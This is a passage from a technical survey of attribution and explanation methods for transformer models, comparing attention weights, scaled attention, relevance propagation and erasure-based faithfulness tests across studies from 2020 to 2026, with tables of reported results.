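*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the whole transformer with rules designed for attention. Gradient × input counts the product αᵢⱼvⱼ twice, because it credits the full product to both the attention weight αᵢⱼ and the value vector vⱼ. AttnLRP gives half to each. The weight's half then passes through the softmax, which the method replaces with its linear approximation at the current scores, to the vectors from which the model computed those scores. Relevance passes unchanged through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector.

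*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that an efficient version of AttnLRP amounts to gradient × input with altered gradient rules at a few types of layer, so it needs only one backward pass. AttnLRP therefore uses much the same ingredients as the methods of Chefer and colleagues, but it follows the model's own vectors to the input instead of reconstructing their path from attention matrices.

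Other methods hold the attention weights fixed and send all relevance through the value vectors. In the invented model, this correctly gives "dreadful" 0.84 and the other two positions 0, because nothing in that model depends on how the weights arose. But in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the words of a review decided the class by directing attention to meaningless tokens. Sending relevance only through the values would assign it to those tokens and none to the words responsible.

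*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared the two routes in a vision transformer. The paper describes attribution as a game in which two players trace a path from the output back to the input, and derives new propagation rules by changing how the players choose their steps. With the attention weights fixed, its best version scored 0.711 on attribution localisation, which measures how well the scores fall within the object's outline. When ordinary gradients through the attention block replaced the value path, the score fell to 0.624. The comparison somewhat favours the value path, because the settings were chosen to localise well with it. The test also used gradients with respect to the vectors entering the block, not attention gradients multiplied by attention weights.

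The same paper tested the established methods on 565 images. Pixel flipping masks up to 20 per cent of the image, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and a lower score means the model's output fell faster.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| Gradient × attention, all layers (2021) | 0.533 | 7.62 |
| Gradient × relevance, all layers (2020) | 0.615 | 7.60 |
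| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Game-based rule, value path only | 0.711 | 7.48 |

AttnLRP, which sends part of the relevance through the weights, did best at pixel flipping. Even with settings chosen for faithfulness, the game-based rule reached only 6.78. Pixel flipping is more direct evidence of what this model relied on than localisation, which rewards scores that stay on the object even though a model may also use the background. Both methods of Chefer and colleagues fell well short of AttnLRP at pixel flipping. The two were practically equal there, as they had been in 2021, but the older one was clearly better at localisation, so its use of relevance propagation helped with localisation but made little difference to pixel flipping.

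These results come from a plain vision transformer with a classification token. Newer designs often lack that token or compute attention differently, so methods that multiply attention maps may not apply to them. *HiLRP* (2026), which covers 10 architectures and 14 methods, reports that no earlier method was reliable across every vision transformer family it examined.

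## 2020 to 2026: why tests of attention-based rationales disagree

Most studies in the attention debate tried to find out which input words mattered to a prediction, usually to help a developer understand a model. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova pointed out that input saliency methods exist for exactly this purpose and asked why anyone should use attention for it instead.

Their argument is about how much of the model each method covers. A method such as gradient × input follows the whole calculation from the word embeddings to the output. An attention weight describes a single point in the middle, after the encoder has combined information from the words and before the output layer. Scaled attention falls in between, because its gradient covers everything after the attention layer but nothing before it.

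Attention weights require no computation beyond the prediction itself, which is one defense of using them. Bastings and Filippova answer that gradients take one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Scaled attention also needs a backward pass, so it saves no computation over gradient × input, but it takes much less than integrated gradients or LIME.

Bastings and Filippova accept another reply, that attention may suit other users and goals. They cite an experiment by Strout and others in which people completed a task faster with supervised attention than with random or ordinary attention. A user who only wants to work faster may not need a faithful explanation.

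Scaled attention has often beaten saliency methods in erasure tests, but the size of its lead, and sometimes its ranking, depends on the test.

### Scaled attention on BERT classifiers

In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted tokens from the input of BERT and two of its variants until the predicted class changed. They took attention from the classification token in the last layer, averaged over heads. The table gives the average share of tokens they had to delete, so lower is better. The task in Evidence Inference is to identify what a medical abstract reports about a treatment, in MultiRC to answer reading comprehension questions, and in SemEval to classify tweets by sentiment.

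| Ranking | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | MultiRC | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| α | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| α∇α | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Both attention-based rankings beat both saliency methods on every dataset except MultiRC, where no ranking did much better than random. This is a substantive answer to Bastings and Filippova, but it does not favour scaled attention over attention alone, which needed fewer deletions on three datasets and the same number on a fourth. Scaled attention had done better on BERT in the same researchers' task-scaling experiments, but for those they had added an extra attention layer just before the output.

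The main purpose of the 2021 study was another repair. During training, a penalty pulled the model's attention towards keyword scores from TextRank, a program that finds the central words of a text without using information about the task. After this training, it took fewer deletions to change the prediction in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and ranking, and F1 fell by at most 0.02. Like the earlier repairs, this produces a different model and does not explain the original one.

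Chrysostomou and Aletras also used attention weights to select 10 or 20 per cent of each text and trained a second classifier on the selected words alone. On Evidence Inference, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.82 with a tenth of each abstract, the same as with the full text. On SST, it reached 0.83 with a fifth of each sentence, compared with 0.91 for the full text. Selecting the words with the repaired model raised the 0.83 to 0.87. They did not try scaled attention in this test.

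Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) did so a year later in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They trained BERT on six sets of reviews and tested each model on its own kind of review and on two others. They used normalised versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and higher scores are better on both. A comprehensiveness of 1 means that removing the rationale lowers the probability as much as blanking the whole text would. The table shows comprehensiveness for some of the 18 pairings. The last column gives the best result among gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a blank input.

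| Trained on | Tested on | Random | α | α∇α | Best saliency method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| SST | IMDb | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Amazon instruments | Amazon instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Amazon instruments | Amazon pantry | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

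Scaled attention came first in all 18 pairings on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The same researchers thus found attention slightly ahead of scaled attention on SST in 2021 but far behind it in 2022. The 2021 test counts deletions until the class changes, whereas the 2022 test averages the fall in probability after masking between 2 and 50 per cent of the tokens. Deleting tokens in ranked order can lower the probability quickly at first and still take many deletions to change the class.

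Chrysostomou and Aletras found that faithfulness scores often rose on unfamiliar reviews, contrary to their expectations. The scores of random rationales often rose too. When a model is less certain of its prediction, removing any words may lower its confidence. They therefore recommend judging a method by how far its score is from the random baseline. By that standard, attention alone gave no useful explanation for the instruments model on either kind of review in the table.

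### Training a second classifier on the rationale

In the 2022 study, second classifiers trained on the words with the highest scaled attention had the highest or joint-highest F1 in 17 of the 18 pairings. The exception was the Yelp model applied to SST, where scaled attention scored 59.3 out of 100, the lowest of the five methods. On IMDb, with 2 per cent of each review, F1 was 87.9 with words chosen by scaled attention, 80.4 with words chosen by attention and 59.8 with words chosen by gradient × input, compared with 91.1 for the full text.

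Chrysostomou and Aletras call such classifiers inherently faithful because their only input is the rationale. That description applies to the second classifier and doesn't establish which words the first one used. The second may do well with words that are informative about the label even if the first hardly relied on them.

Which words are selected can also reveal the first model's answer. Scaled attention depends on the predicted class, so it might select different kinds of words for different predictions, like the code Bai and colleagues found in attention weights. This cannot fully explain its success, because gradient × input also depends on the class and did badly.

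Chrysostomou and Aletras expected high sufficiency and comprehensiveness to predict a good second classifier. The 36 rank correlations across the 18 pairings ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, and only 4 were statistically significant. Each correlation compared only a few methods, so only near-perfect agreement could reach significance, but the wide range still shows that one test is a poor substitute for the other.

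Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared how each method ranked the words in the same text when explaining models trained on different kinds of reviews. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave similar rankings across models, while scaled attention and DeepLIFT gave quite different ones. They took low agreement across models as a sign that a method is less tied to misleading patterns in the training data. A simpler reading is that rankings that hardly change with the model may reflect the text more than the model.

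### Whether the top-scored input supports the prediction

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure how much the highest-ranked words matter as a group. They can fail to detect when an explanation presents evidence against a prediction as evidence for it. Liu and colleagues designed a test for this error, which they call a faithfulness violation.

For each example, the test takes the input x\* with the largest score w in absolute value, removes it, and records the change in the probability of the predicted class:

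ΔC = m(x) − m(x without x\*)

A positive score implies that the input supports the prediction, so removing the input should lower the probability and make ΔC positive. A negative score implies the opposite. A violation occurs when the score w and ΔC have opposite signs. Suppose a model classifies a restaurant review as negative, and "good" gets the largest positive score. If removing "good" makes the model more confident that the review is negative, the score has the wrong sign.

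Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets. Seven of the datasets contain text and cover sentiment, topics, paraphrases, inference and question answering. The other two, VQA 2.0 and GQA, contain questions about images, and their inputs can be image regions. For text, the researchers used four classifiers with a recurrent or convolutional encoder. For questions about images, they used two older systems and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT. They removed inputs in three ways and averaged the results.

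The table gives the share of examples with a violation and the comprehensiveness (higher is better). The last four methods apply only to transformers. For transformers, α∇α refers to the last layer.

| Method | Violations, other models | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, other models | Comprehensiveness, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.060 | 0.028 |
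| Attention (α) | 0.309 | 0.454 | 0.248 | 0.136 |
| Attention × vector length | 0.244 | 0.423 | 0.257 | 0.146 |
| Gradient × input | 0.121 | 0.501 | 0.310 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 | 0.370 | 0.120 |
| α∇α | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.359 | 0.127 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.434 | – | 0.073 |
| Relevance, last layer | – | 0.461 | – | 0.148 |
| Gradient × relevance, all layers (2020) | – | 0.265 | – | 0.194 |
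| Gradient × attention, all layers (2021) | – | 0.212 | – | 0.318 |

In the models without self-attention, multiplying attention by its gradient reduced violations from 31 to 7 per cent. In the transformers, it reduced them from 45 to 29 per cent, and Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method, which combines these products across all layers, reached 21 per cent. Methods that multiply by an attention gradient produced the fewest violations, though every method produced some.

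Attention alone did so badly because its weights are never negative, so the top input always appears to support the prediction. Weighting by vector length has the same defect. Liu and colleagues also tested multiplying attention by only the gradient's sign or only its size, to find out how much the sign contributes.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
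| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The row with only the sign shows how often a gradient's sign wrongly predicts the effect of removing an input in trained models, which the algebra of the product does not determine. Multiplying by the sign leaves the same input ranked first and changes only the predicted direction of its effect. For the most heavily weighted input, that direction was still wrong in 16 to 27 per cent of examples. The word "film" in the earlier example was such a case. The size of the gradient helps by ranking a more influential input first, because removing a strong piece of evidence usually has the effect its gradient predicts.

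Getting the sign right does not guarantee a good ranking. In the transformers, last-layer α∇α had far fewer violations than attention but slightly lower comprehensiveness. In the other models, integrated gradients had more violations than α∇α but slightly higher comprehensiveness. These results partly reconcile the two studies of BERT, because a product that improves the sign may improve the order in some models and not in others. However, the transformer results come from only two models and one kind of task, so they are weak evidence about BERT in particular.

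They also complicate Bastings and Filippova's argument. Gradient × input covers the full calculation, yet in the transformers it got the direction wrong half the time, more often than random scores did. Liu and colleagues suspected that depth was the problem. When they added nonlinear layers to the simpler classifiers, violations increased for almost every method.

The test examines only one input per example and treats a negligible rise in probability the same as a large one. It also requires removing that input, so it shares the main difficulty of erasure tests.

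### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting half the words of a review often leaves text that no one would write. Bastings and Filippova warn that the predicted probability may then fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because an important word is missing.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this objection too weak as it stands. For one trained model, the cause of the fall is not in doubt, since only the input changed. A model whose training data included such inputs would be a different model.

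Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the result depends on things an explanation should not reflect. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment and measures a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Every comparison then uses the model's prediction for the mask token alone. The task's training data never contained that input, so the prediction depends largely on the model's random starting values and on what it learned before training on the task. People who read importance scores expect them to show what the model has learned about the words. Hase and colleagues call scores that show something else socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

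They compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with the mask token, setting their embeddings to zero, hiding them from the model's attention, and averaging the predictions over likely replacement words. They removed the same randomly chosen words each way and used accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the remaining input was to the model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on SST and SNLI.

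Hiding words from attention and replacing them with the mask token were the best ways to remove them. With BERT on SST, zeroing the embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using the mask token, although both methods removed the same words. With RoBERTa, deleting words was up to 4.7 points worse than hiding them from attention. An erasure test therefore measures both the loss of the words' information and the model's reaction to the gap, in proportions that depend on the removal method.

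Hase and colleagues propose adding incomplete texts to the training data. For each training example, they included a copy that kept between 5 and 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by as much as 22.9 points. The removal methods also became nearly equivalent.

The new training also reversed the ranking of LIME and Anchors on SNLI. Anchors looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction. On sufficiency in its original sense, where lower is better, Anchors scored 11.9 and LIME 20.0 on ordinary models. On the models trained with incomplete texts, Anchors scored 31.0 and LIME 27.1. Part of Anchors' advantage had come from how ordinary models react to incomplete texts.

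Scores often looked worse after the new training, but Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary models only seem easier to explain, because unfamiliar fragments push their confidence to extremes. The new training also changes the model being explained, as the attention repairs did.

### Tests that favour methods built like them

Leave-one-out assigns importance the same way a deletion test checks it. Ju and colleagues conclude that erasure tests are themselves attribution methods, so their objection to scoring one method against another applies to these tests too.

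They demonstrated the problem by testing three explanation methods with BERT on SST. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with other words that BERT considers likely in that position. HEDGE keeps a phrase and replaces everything else with a padding token. They scored each method on tests that removed words in each of these three ways, with higher scores being better.

| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads words |
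|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled it, and the winner of each of the three tests stayed the same when the scores were computed a second way. The comparison between deletion and replacement is the most informative because those two tests differ only in how they remove words. The padding test differs from them in another way too, because it also removes the words that a method ranks as unimportant.

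Ju and colleagues go too far in inferring that nobody should use erasure tests to compare attribution methods. A deletion test correctly measures what happens when words are deleted, which may be exactly what a developer wants to know. A method that wins under several kinds of removal also has stronger support than one that wins only under its own kind, but a small lead in a single test is weak evidence.

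Hase and colleagues showed that a search can directly optimise scores on these tests. They gave each method about 1,000 runs of the model per text, and included a search that tried random sets of words and kept the one with the best score. On sufficiency, this random search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, and a more systematic search did better still. The sets of words it found count as the best explanations under the test, although the search chose them only for their scores. If sufficiency is only an approximate sign of faithfulness, optimising it may select words that score well without faithfully explaining the prediction.

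### Erasing words in part

Ordinary erasure treats every word in the rationale alike and ignores the importance scores of the rest, so two methods that select the same five words get the same result, even if one gives almost all the importance to a single word. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed a softer version that removes part of every word, with the amount depending on the word's importance score. If a word has a score of 0.8, soft comprehensiveness sets each number in its embedding to zero with a probability of 0.8, while soft sufficiency keeps each number with that probability.

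To compare the hard and soft measures, they checked how often each rated a real explanation better than random scores for the same text. They used four datasets and five explanation methods. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the real explanation scored better.

| Measure | α | α∇α | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.358 | 0.428 | 0.372 |
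| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.561 |
| Sufficiency | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.294 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.479 | 0.480 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.441 |

The soft measures scored real explanations above random ones more often, but still only slightly more often than chance, and soft sufficiency did so no more often than chance. These low figures could mean that either the measures or the explanations are poor. The comparison cannot show which, because it assumes that a real explanation is usually more faithful than a random one.

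The ranking of the methods also changed. Scaled attention fell from second on comprehensiveness to last on soft comprehensiveness, while DeepLIFT rose from second-to-last place to first. On soft sufficiency, scaled attention ranked first by a margin of 0.001.

Soft erasure alters the input less drastically, since a word disappears entirely only if its score is very high, but the model did not see partly zeroed embeddings in training either. The result also depends on how scores are converted into probabilities, because attention weights sum to 1 over the whole text, while scaled attention can be negative. One method can erase more than another because its scores are larger, even if both rank the words identically.

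### Disagreement between explanation methods

The choice of test would matter less if good explanation methods agreed with one another. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured agreement with Kendall's τ on 500 texts from each of five datasets. They compared attention weights in a recurrent classifier, and attention rollout in DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), with five other methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two based on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit.

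The average τ between the five methods, excluding pairs of nearly identical methods, was 0.43 for the recurrent model and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Their average τ with attention was 0.18 for the recurrent model and 0.17 for DistilBERT, so in DistilBERT, attention rollout agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with one another. The two models differed most on SST, where the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the recurrent model and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

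At least for transformers, these figures undermine the use of low agreement as evidence against attention, as in Jain and Wallace's experiment, because the same reasoning would rule out nearly all the methods. Neely and colleagues suggest that a text may have several equally faithful rankings, since any ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour. For example, if two sentences contradict each other because of two words, it is unclear which word should rank first.

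Several of the methods might instead be wrong in different ways. The table from Liu and colleagues is consistent with this: in transformers, most methods gave the wrong direction for the top input in over 40 per cent of examples. Because disagreement is widespread, most users cannot swap one method for another and expect the same answer, though agreement between methods would not establish which explanation is right.

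Methods with a low τ might still agree about the few words that matter most. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), which also rejects rank correlation as a test of attention, cites a study that found widespread disagreement even when only the top-ranked words were compared, whether the number of words was fixed or varied with the text.

### Breast scans in 2026

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen ran into most of these difficulties again in a medical study from September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing, and the model classified 57 per cent of those correctly. They then tested seven ways of highlighting the parts of a scan that mattered for the classification.

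The deletion test removed patches of the scan in order of their scores, either by replacing them with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan, or by hiding them from the transformer's attention. It measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a smaller area is better. Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to attention rollout. Grad-CAM weights the features inside an image model by the gradient for the class, and its variant HiResCAM multiplies each feature by its own gradient.

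| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Hidden from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method was within about 0.01 of random. Black and white corresponded to values outside the range of any test scan, so a few such patches may have disturbed the model wherever they were. When Poolpol and colleagues hid patches from attention, all the methods in the table clearly beat random. They recommend this kind of removal, as Hase and colleagues had for text, and note that medical imaging studies still rarely use it.

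Poolpol and colleagues stress that the best explanation method depends on how patches are removed. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the top two places each time and their confidence intervals overlap. The choice of removal method mattered more for whether the test could distinguish good explanation methods from random ones at all.

The reverse test starts with an empty scan and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a larger area is better. Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention by positive gradients, scored 0.525 and a random ranking scored 0.505, a difference within the margin of error. Grad-SAM had clearly beaten the random ranking in the deletion test, so a study that reported only one of these tests could have called the method faithful or no better than chance, depending on which test it used.

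Poolpol and colleagues also tested how much of the advantage of gradient-based methods comes from using the class being explained. They averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes and used absolute gradients, which made the maps independent of the class, as attention is. In the deletion test, gradient attention rollout's score then rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as the 0.407 of last-layer attention. Grad-SAM's score barely changed, at 0.403.

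They conclude that access to the class explains part of the advantage. The original comparison may still be fair, because someone who asks why the model called a scan malignant wants evidence for that class, and a method that cannot distinguish classes answers that question less well. Absolute gradients also discard the sign, which Liu and colleagues had found to be an important part of the gradient's benefit.

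### What studies with people measure

In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, although the methods scored quite differently on the deletion and insertion tests. A radiologist might find all the maps convincing, which would make them plausible. But a model can rely on something other than the lesion, and a faithful map would then look wrong to the radiologist.

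Ju and colleagues trained BERT to choose the right answer to a question about a passage, then replaced the questions with empty text. The model kept its original answer 64 per cent of the time. A person asked to mark the important words would certainly include some from the question, but a faithful explanation of this model would often give those words little importance. Rationales marked by people therefore cannot serve as the correct answer in a test of faithfulness. For similar reasons, Chrysostomou and Aletras did not involve people in either of their studies, citing work by Atanasova and others in which faithfulness and plausibility did not correlate.

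An explanation's usefulness differs from its plausibility, and experiments can measure it by what people do with the explanation. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) randomly divided 180 people with no background in machine learning into nine groups. All the groups saw a model's classifications of bird photographs, and eight also saw explanations, each from a different method. Participants then predicted whether the model would classify other images correctly. Akula and Zhu counted trust in the model as justified when participants correctly predicted its successes and failures.

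Groups that saw heat maps did not predict the model's performance significantly better than the group that saw no explanations. Explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on what would have to change for the model to give a different answer did help people predict it. People rated the usefulness of these explanations between 6.1 and 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1.

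Despite its title, the study did not test attention weights. The model was VGG-16, a convolutional network without an attention layer, and the "attention" explanations were heat maps from LIME, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and two other methods. Several of these are the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova would use instead of attention. The results are evidence that heat maps of birds did not help people predict a model's errors. A faithful heat map can still fail in this way, because it shows where the model found its evidence but not whether that evidence will lead to the right species.

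## 2023 to 2026: explaining the text that large language models generate

A classifier makes one prediction for each text, while a large language model that answers in 200 tokens makes 200. Each prediction is a choice from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Existing attribution methods still apply to each prediction because it is a classification. But users usually want to know why the model wrote a whole sentence or reached its final answer.

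### Measuring influence without decision flips

Serrano and Smith had warned that a decision flip means little when a model chooses from a whole vocabulary. If a small change to the prompt makes a model write "twelve" instead of "12", its output has changed but its answer has not. Studies of generation therefore usually hold the original output fixed and measure how much less likely it becomes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the top-k drop:

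log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without its k highest-ranked parts)

Here X is the model's input text, Y is the text it generated, and p(Y | X) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in Y. If removing five sentences lowers the probability of an answer from 0.5 to 0.05, the top-5 drop is log 10, or about 2.3. The measure is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, which suits long answers because their probabilities are tiny.

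The top-k drop depends only on the highest scores. To test the rest, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also remove many random selections of parts. For each selection, they add up the scores of the parts that remain. They then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the output. This correlation is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It favours any method whose scores are all positive, because the sum grows with the number of parts that remain, and the probability usually does too.

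Holding the output fixed can also hide the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt gives the numbers in an arithmetic problem, and the model writes "the bags hold 12 apples" before its final answer. If a test leaves that sentence in place, removing the original numbers may hardly affect the final answer, even though the model needed them to reach it. The test measures only what the prompt contributes beyond the text already generated.

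### Learning how much to trust each attention head

The simplest way to explain generated text with attention is to average the weights over all heads and layers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that this works for some models and fails badly for others. In one example, a head of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the distances of three field goals when the model answered a question about them, while two other heads, which an average counts equally, attended to apparently unrelated words.

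Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θₕ for each head h and scores a part s of the earlier text by

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × (attention that head h gives to s)

The attention is summed over the tokens in s and averaged over the generated tokens. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each, hid about half of the earlier tokens, chosen at random, from the model's attention. They recorded the probability of the original output each time, then fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of one run of the model and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

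AT2 resembles scaled attention with the gradient replaced by a constant, because it gives each head the same coefficient in every text. It therefore needs no backward pass, but it can't distinguish a text where the token a head attends to most supports the output from one where that token opposes it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions about documents or summarised them. They also tested it on a reasoning model, tracing its final answers to its intermediate thoughts. On both the top-5 drop and LDS, AT2 beat averaged attention and input gradients. It roughly matched a much more computationally intensive method that, like LIME, fits a new linear model for each text to the effects of many removals. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Removing the passages AT2 scored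 lowest improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, where most of the passages supplied with a question are irrelevant.

AT2 has an advantage in these tests because they measure the effects of removal, which it learned to predict. The gradient baseline was also weak. It used the absolute size of the gradient for each token's embedding, which measures sensitivity but discards the sign. The comparison included no method based on attention gradients. Still, AT2's coefficients carried over to texts it had not seen, so the attention weights contain information about what matters, but a plain average obscures it.

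Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason at length about images. Their system, vStream, groups similar image patches into regions and learns one coefficient per head from the effects of hiding regions. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. The table gives averages over five kinds of task for one of their four models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Higher values are better for LDS and the top-5 drop.

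| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach 0.31 instead of zero, probably because they are all positive. Compared with that baseline, average attention is only slightly informative. With learned coefficients, the same attention weights match the best of the other methods in about a hundredth of the time.

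### Gradients and attention at every generated token

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026) introduced in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, computes a new gradient for each generated token. At each step it takes the model's raw score for the token it is about to write. In a given layer, it computes the gradient g of that score with respect to the attention output at the newest position. Earlier token j then receives

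max(g · (αⱼvⱼ), 0)

where vⱼ is its value vector. The method adds these scores over several layers and combines them over the generated tokens.

The product of vⱼ and g, the gradient with respect to the attention output, is the attention gradient ∇αⱼ. With the model's own weights, the formula is therefore the positive part of scaled attention, much as in Grad-SAM. Because softmax concentrates attention on a few tokens, Huang and Chan replace these weights with the scores that enter softmax, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For "a dreadful film", with scores of 0, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, whereas Grad-ELLM uses 0, 1 and 0.5. This spreads credit to tokens similar to the most attended one, but the result no longer estimates what each vector contributed, since the model did not use those weights. Grad-ELLM also credits each position with information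 that earlier layers moved there.

Grad-ELLM is fast, taking 0.32 seconds to explain a film review with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.31 for attention alone, 0.63 for gradient × input and 6.45 for integrated gradients. Value zeroing, which blanks one token's representation at a time, took 45 seconds.

For their tests, Huang and Chan modified a form of soft erasure that Zhao and Shan had adapted to language models in 2024. It keeps each input token with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens move. The distance between the old probabilities pᵢ and the new ones qᵢ is

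H(p, q) = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Sufficiency is high when keeping the top-scored tokens keeps this distance small, and comprehensiveness is high when removing them makes it large. Both are relative to the effect of blanking the whole input.

Methods with larger scores keep more words, which raises their sufficiency. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, Grad-ELLM 62, attention 17 and value zeroing 8. Random scores reached 0.132 on sufficiency, well above attention (0.052) and higher than every method except Grad-ELLM (0.138). Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all the scores of a text to a power that brings their average to a chosen value. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, lowers the expected share of words kept from 47 to 33 per cent. They repeat the test for shares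 from 5 to 95 per cent and report the area under the resulting curve.

After this correction, Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but neither lead is convincing. On one model it scored 0.520, against 0.517 for DeepLIFT and 0.499 for random scores. On the other it scored 0.919 against 0.887, but that lead comes from one dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Scores on BoolQ ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, so removing some words changed the output more than blanking everything, and random scores got 1.89. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 and last-layer attention 0.57. On sufficiency, attention alone scored higher than Grad-ELLM on both models and on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Huang and Chan also used the scores they report to choose Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each dataset and model, an advantage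 the other methods didn't have.

Huang and Chan repeated the test with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that removing a word took away its content without shifting attention to other words. Several methods then consistently beat last-layer attention. They infer that some words that receive high attention have little effect on the output, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for separator tokens in BERT.

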